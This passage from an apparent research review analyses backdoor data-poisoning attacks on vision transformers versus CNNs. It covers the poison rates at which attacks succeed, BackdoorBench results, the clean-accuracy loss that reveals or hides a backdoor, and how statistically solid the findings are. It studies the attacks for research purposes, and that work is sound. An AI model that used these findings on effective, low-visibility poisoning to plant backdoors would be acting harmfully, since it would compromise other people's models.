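Comparing networks by $\rho_{50}$, the poison rate at which half of attacks succeed, would show how much poison each one needs, whereas ASR at a 10% poison rate mostly shows that both received enough for the attack to work. Toxicologists compare poisons by the dose that kills half the animals for much the same reason.

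Yuan and colleagues measured such a curve for DeiT-T with the aligned 16-pixel white square. ASR jumped from almost zero at a 1% poison rate to 94.19% at 2%, so $\rho_{50}$ lies between those two rates. ASR then rose slowly to 95.34% at 3%, 95.64% at 4% and 96.29% at 10%, and these later values alone would not show where the jump occurred.

The only result for ResNet-18 is at a 10% poison rate, and it would fit a $\rho_{50}$ of 0.2% as well as one of 5%. The comparison at 10% shows how reliably the trigger works once a network has learned it, so a network that responds slightly less reliably there could still need less poison to learn the trigger.

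The value of $\rho_{50}$ also depends on the trigger. With a patch optimised to attract attention, Yuan and colleagues got an ASR of 95.25% on DeiT-T at a poison rate of 0.2%, while the white square had no effect at that rate. Comparing two networks by $\rho_{50}$ makes sense only if the trigger and training are the same for both.

Lin and colleagues' ViT had a $\rho_{50}$ of roughly 0.4%, estimated by interpolating on a logarithmic scale between its ASRs at poison rates of 0.16% and 0.62%. ResNet-50's ASR was already well above 50% at the lower rate, so the ViT needed more than twice as much poison to reach 50%, assuming that ASR rises steadily with the poison rate. Some of this difference is probably because the triggers were made for a CNN.

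Measurements near $\rho_{50}$ are noisier. Wu and colleagues report that ASR often fluctuates a lot when an experimenter repeats an attack with a new random choice of images to poison. They compared four ways of choosing the images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a ResNet18 variant. The method made a considerable difference at a 1% poison rate, but most methods gave similar results at 10%. Studies at low poison rates therefore need several runs, each with a different set of poisoned images.

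Their measurements during training suggest why the curve can be so steep. With the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean ones, and these gradients were more closely aligned because they all pushed towards the same class. But when only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, their combined effect was too weak to dominate the updates. The network also forgot poisoned images less often at higher poison rates and with stronger blends. A modest increase in poisoning might therefore be enough for the network to retain a backdoor it would otherwise keep forgetting.

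### BackdoorBench's five rates

BackdoorBench comes closest to full dose-response curves for both kinds of network. Wu and colleagues tested PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 on four datasets, with poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. This is a wider range than in most of the literature. A 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, also called *SoK*, found that more than 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

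For PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without a defence, ASR rose with the poison rate for most attacks. The five poison rates tested are far apart. If an attack fails at 1% and works at 5%, $\rho_{50}$ could be anywhere in between, so two networks could both show this pattern even if one needs almost five times as much poison as the other.

Karayalçin and colleagues report that at a 1% poison rate, attacks on some of the benchmark's ViT-B/16 models reached an ASR of only about 40% to 70%, and lower rates generally failed. For those attacks, $\rho_{50}$ must therefore be close to 1%.

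One of the paper's analyses excluded every model with an ASR below 90%. Six attacks at three poison rates would make 18 models on CIFAR-10, but only 12 remained. The six excluded models may be the six with a 1% poison rate, in which case every attack on CIFAR-10 fell short of 90% at that rate. On TinyImageNet, three attacks at the same rates would make nine models, and eight remained, so at least two of those attacks must have reached 90% with 1% poison.

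At a 1% rate, TinyImageNet has twice as many poisoned images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class. If the six missing CIFAR-10 models are the ones poisoned at 1%, the total number of poisoned images may matter more than the number per class in all-to-one attacks. Differences in training between the two datasets could also explain the pattern.

The low-frequency attack, whose ASR stayed below 5% on every available ViT, may need far more than 10% poison. It evidently worked on PreAct-ResNet18, because Wu and colleagues describe its trigger as generalising well there. The large apparent difference in favour of the transformer may be due to the trigger, which Wu and colleagues say the attack optimises. They supply ready-made triggers with their code, and if they optimised these on a CNN, the ViT might have resisted the attack only because the trigger did not suit it, as may have happened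 in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

The networks in BackdoorBench probably also differ in pretraining. The table gives their accuracy in per cent after ordinary training on clean data.

| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19 | ConvNeXt-tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65 | 92.09 | 92.40 | 96.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97 | 66.48 | 73.46 | 84.59 |
| GTSRB | 98.11 | 98.01 | 97.60 | 98.84 |
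| TinyImageNet | 57.81 | 44.94 | 66.11 | 76.98 |

ViT-B/16 almost certainly started from pretrained weights. It was more accurate than PreAct-ResNet18 by almost 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 19 on TinyImageNet, which would be very unlikely for a transformer with 86 million weights trained on only 50,000 or 100,000 images. Lee and colleagues' much smaller DeiT-tiny, trained from scratch, was less accurate than ResNet18 even on CIFAR-10.

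*Long Tailed Backdoor Attack* (Pang, 2026), whose supplement links to BackdoorBench's code, gives the same explanation for a similar result. It attributes its ViT's higher clean accuracy, compared with ResNet18, to pretraining on ImageNet.

It is harder to tell whether ConvNeXt-tiny was pretrained, because it is less accurate than PreAct-ResNet18 on two datasets and more accurate on the other two. PreAct-ResNet18's accuracy is typical of training from scratch, so a difference in $\rho_{50}$ between PreAct-ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 could come from pretraining as easily as from architecture.

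### What the backdoor costs in clean accuracy

Allowing for lost clean accuracy changes how the results of Yuan and colleagues look. The table shows how many percentage points each network lost.

| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square at (0,0) | 1.21 | 2.95 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| 24-pixel square at (0,0) | 1.57 | 3.23 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| 32-pixel square at (0,0) | 1.31 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
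| 16-pixel square at (8,8) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 4.40 | 1.39 |
| Hello Kitty blend, α = 0.02 | 10.42 | 6.97 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Hello Kitty blend, α = 0.04 | 2.80 | 3.31 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With the fainter blend, the attack lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 69.1% to 58.7%, a drop that a victim who knew the model's usual accuracy would notice. DeiT-T's accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 71.4%, which would go unnoticed, but the attack on it usually failed. So the study's largest gap between transformers and CNNs comes from a setting in which the attacker did not get a usable backdoor in either model.

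One way to combine the two measures is to count an attack as successful only if ASR exceeds 90% and clean accuracy falls by less than a set amount. With a limit of 2 points, 9 of the 12 attacks on DeiTs and 5 of the 12 on ResNets succeed. With a limit of 5 points, 10 succeed on each family. The DeiTs therefore look easier to backdoor if the victim checks accuracy closely, but not if the victim is less careful. These limits are arbitrary, and the six triggers are too similar to serve as independent tests.

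Lost accuracy can also inflate ASR, as it may have done for ViT-Base under WaNet. To correct for this, let $F$ be the share of clean images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. If the trigger acts independently of these errors, the share of the remaining images on which it works is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - F}{1 - F}.$$

In the worst case for ResNet-18, all the additional errors go to the target class and $F$ is about 10.4%. Correcting for this lowers its ASR on the fainter blend only from 94.8% to 94.2%, so false alarms cannot explain its lead over the DeiTs. The correction matters much more when ASR is low. ViT-Base's WaNet ASR would fall from 41.8% to about 32% if $F$ were 14%, the upper estimate given earlier.

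Some of the lost accuracy may come from the extra training rather than from the poison. Yuan and colleagues compared each backdoored network with the official model it started from. A better control would be the same model after one epoch of fine-tuning on clean ImageNet with the same learning rate. If the ResNets also lost 2 or 3 points in that control, the poison would have caused much less of the loss in most rows of the table.

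Longer training can lower clean accuracy in transformers too. With the optimised patch, DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B lost 4.4, 7.3 and 5.1 points of clean accuracy by the tenth epoch, although ASR had already reached 100% after the first. Yuan and colleagues attribute this loss to overfitting to the target class. A DeiT given more time to learn the faint cartoon might therefore lose some of its apparent advantage in clean accuracy.

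Clean-label attacks have a separate limit, because they alter only images of the target class. A 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 images, which is the whole class. Wu and colleagues ran such an attack on their ResNet18 variant and measured accuracy on a sample of clean training images. It was 99% at a 5% poison rate and 92% at 10%. A network that had stopped recognising unaltered images of the target class would lose up to 10 points, so the 7-point drop is consistent with that explanation.

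Yuan and colleagues saw the same thing in DeiT-T with their optimised patch. When they altered 90% of the target class, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 93.4%, but when they altered all of it, accuracy fell to 84.4%. On a dataset with two classes, cats and dogs, it fell from 95.9% to 48.4%. Both drops are roughly what we would expect if the network stopped recognising one class. Their poison rate for these tests appears to be a share of the target class, so "10%" means 10% of that class, or 1% of CIFAR-10.

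### Ten pairs of fifty images

The results of Subramanya and colleagues are far enough from 100% to separate the networks, but each ASR rests on only 500 test images, 50 for each of ten pairs. The standard error from the choice of images is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}},$$

where $p$ is the ASR. For BadNets, this gives 2.1 points for ViT-Base, whose ASR was 69.6%, and 2.2 for VGG16, whose ASR was 63.0%. The standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points if the errors are independent. ViT-Base's lead of 6.6 points is 2.2 times that, which would usually count as just significant.

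But this calculation treats the ten pairs as fixed, and another random draw of ten would have given different averages. The supplement by Subramanya and colleagues lists the HTBA results for each pair on four networks. All four were tested on the same pairs, so the right quantity is the difference between two networks' results on each pair. If $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{10}$. The table is in percentage points.

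| Comparison on HTBA | Mean lead | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base over ResNet50 | 26.6 | 18.7 | 5.9 | 13 to 40 |
| ViT-Base over PatchConv | 23.0 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 10 to 36 |
| ViT-Base over ResNet18 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 5.8 | 7 to 33 |
| ResNet18 over ResNet50 | 7.0 | 17.9 | 5.7 | −6 to 20 |

ViT-Base's leads over the two ResNets are too large to be explained by the choice of pairs, although the size of those leads is very uncertain. The difference between the ResNets could easily be chance, which weakens the earlier contrast with Nagaonkar and colleagues, who found them in the opposite order.

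The supplement has no such list for VGG16 or for BadNets. However, the standard deviation is close to 18 in all four rows, so we can reasonably assume a similar value for the missing comparisons. ViT-Base's leads over VGG16, 6.6 points on BadNets and 6.4 on HTBA, would then each have a standard error of nearly 6 and a 95% interval from about −7 to 20. This is equally weak evidence for ViT-Base being easier to backdoor than VGG16 and for the two being alike.

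Under the same assumption, ViT-Base's 13.4-point BadNets lead over ResNet18 is borderline, with an interval from roughly zero to 27 points. The interval for its 17.2-point lead over ResNet50 would still exclude zero.

Even with unlimited test images, the standard error would fall only from 5.9 to about 5 points. With 50 images for each pair, the choice of images accounts for about a quarter of the variance in ViT-Base's lead over ResNet50. The rest comes from real differences between pairs and from chance in training, since each pair requires a new training run. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points would require around 60 pairs.

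The experiments by Yuan and colleagues have the opposite weakness, because they give only one figure for each setting and so don't show how much a second training run would differ. They use almost 50,000 test images, which keeps the standard error from the choice of images under 0.2 points. ResNet-18's 1.4-point lead over DeiT-T on the shifted square is too large to be explained by that error, but it could still come from variation between training runs.

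Repeating the runs would still leave only a few networks on each side. Subramanya and colleagues found a higher BadNets ASR on both transformers than on any of the three CNNs. If architecture family had no effect and the five networks were ranked at random, the two transformers would take the top two places one time in ten. With four networks of each kind, the chance of the transformers taking the top four places would be one in 70.
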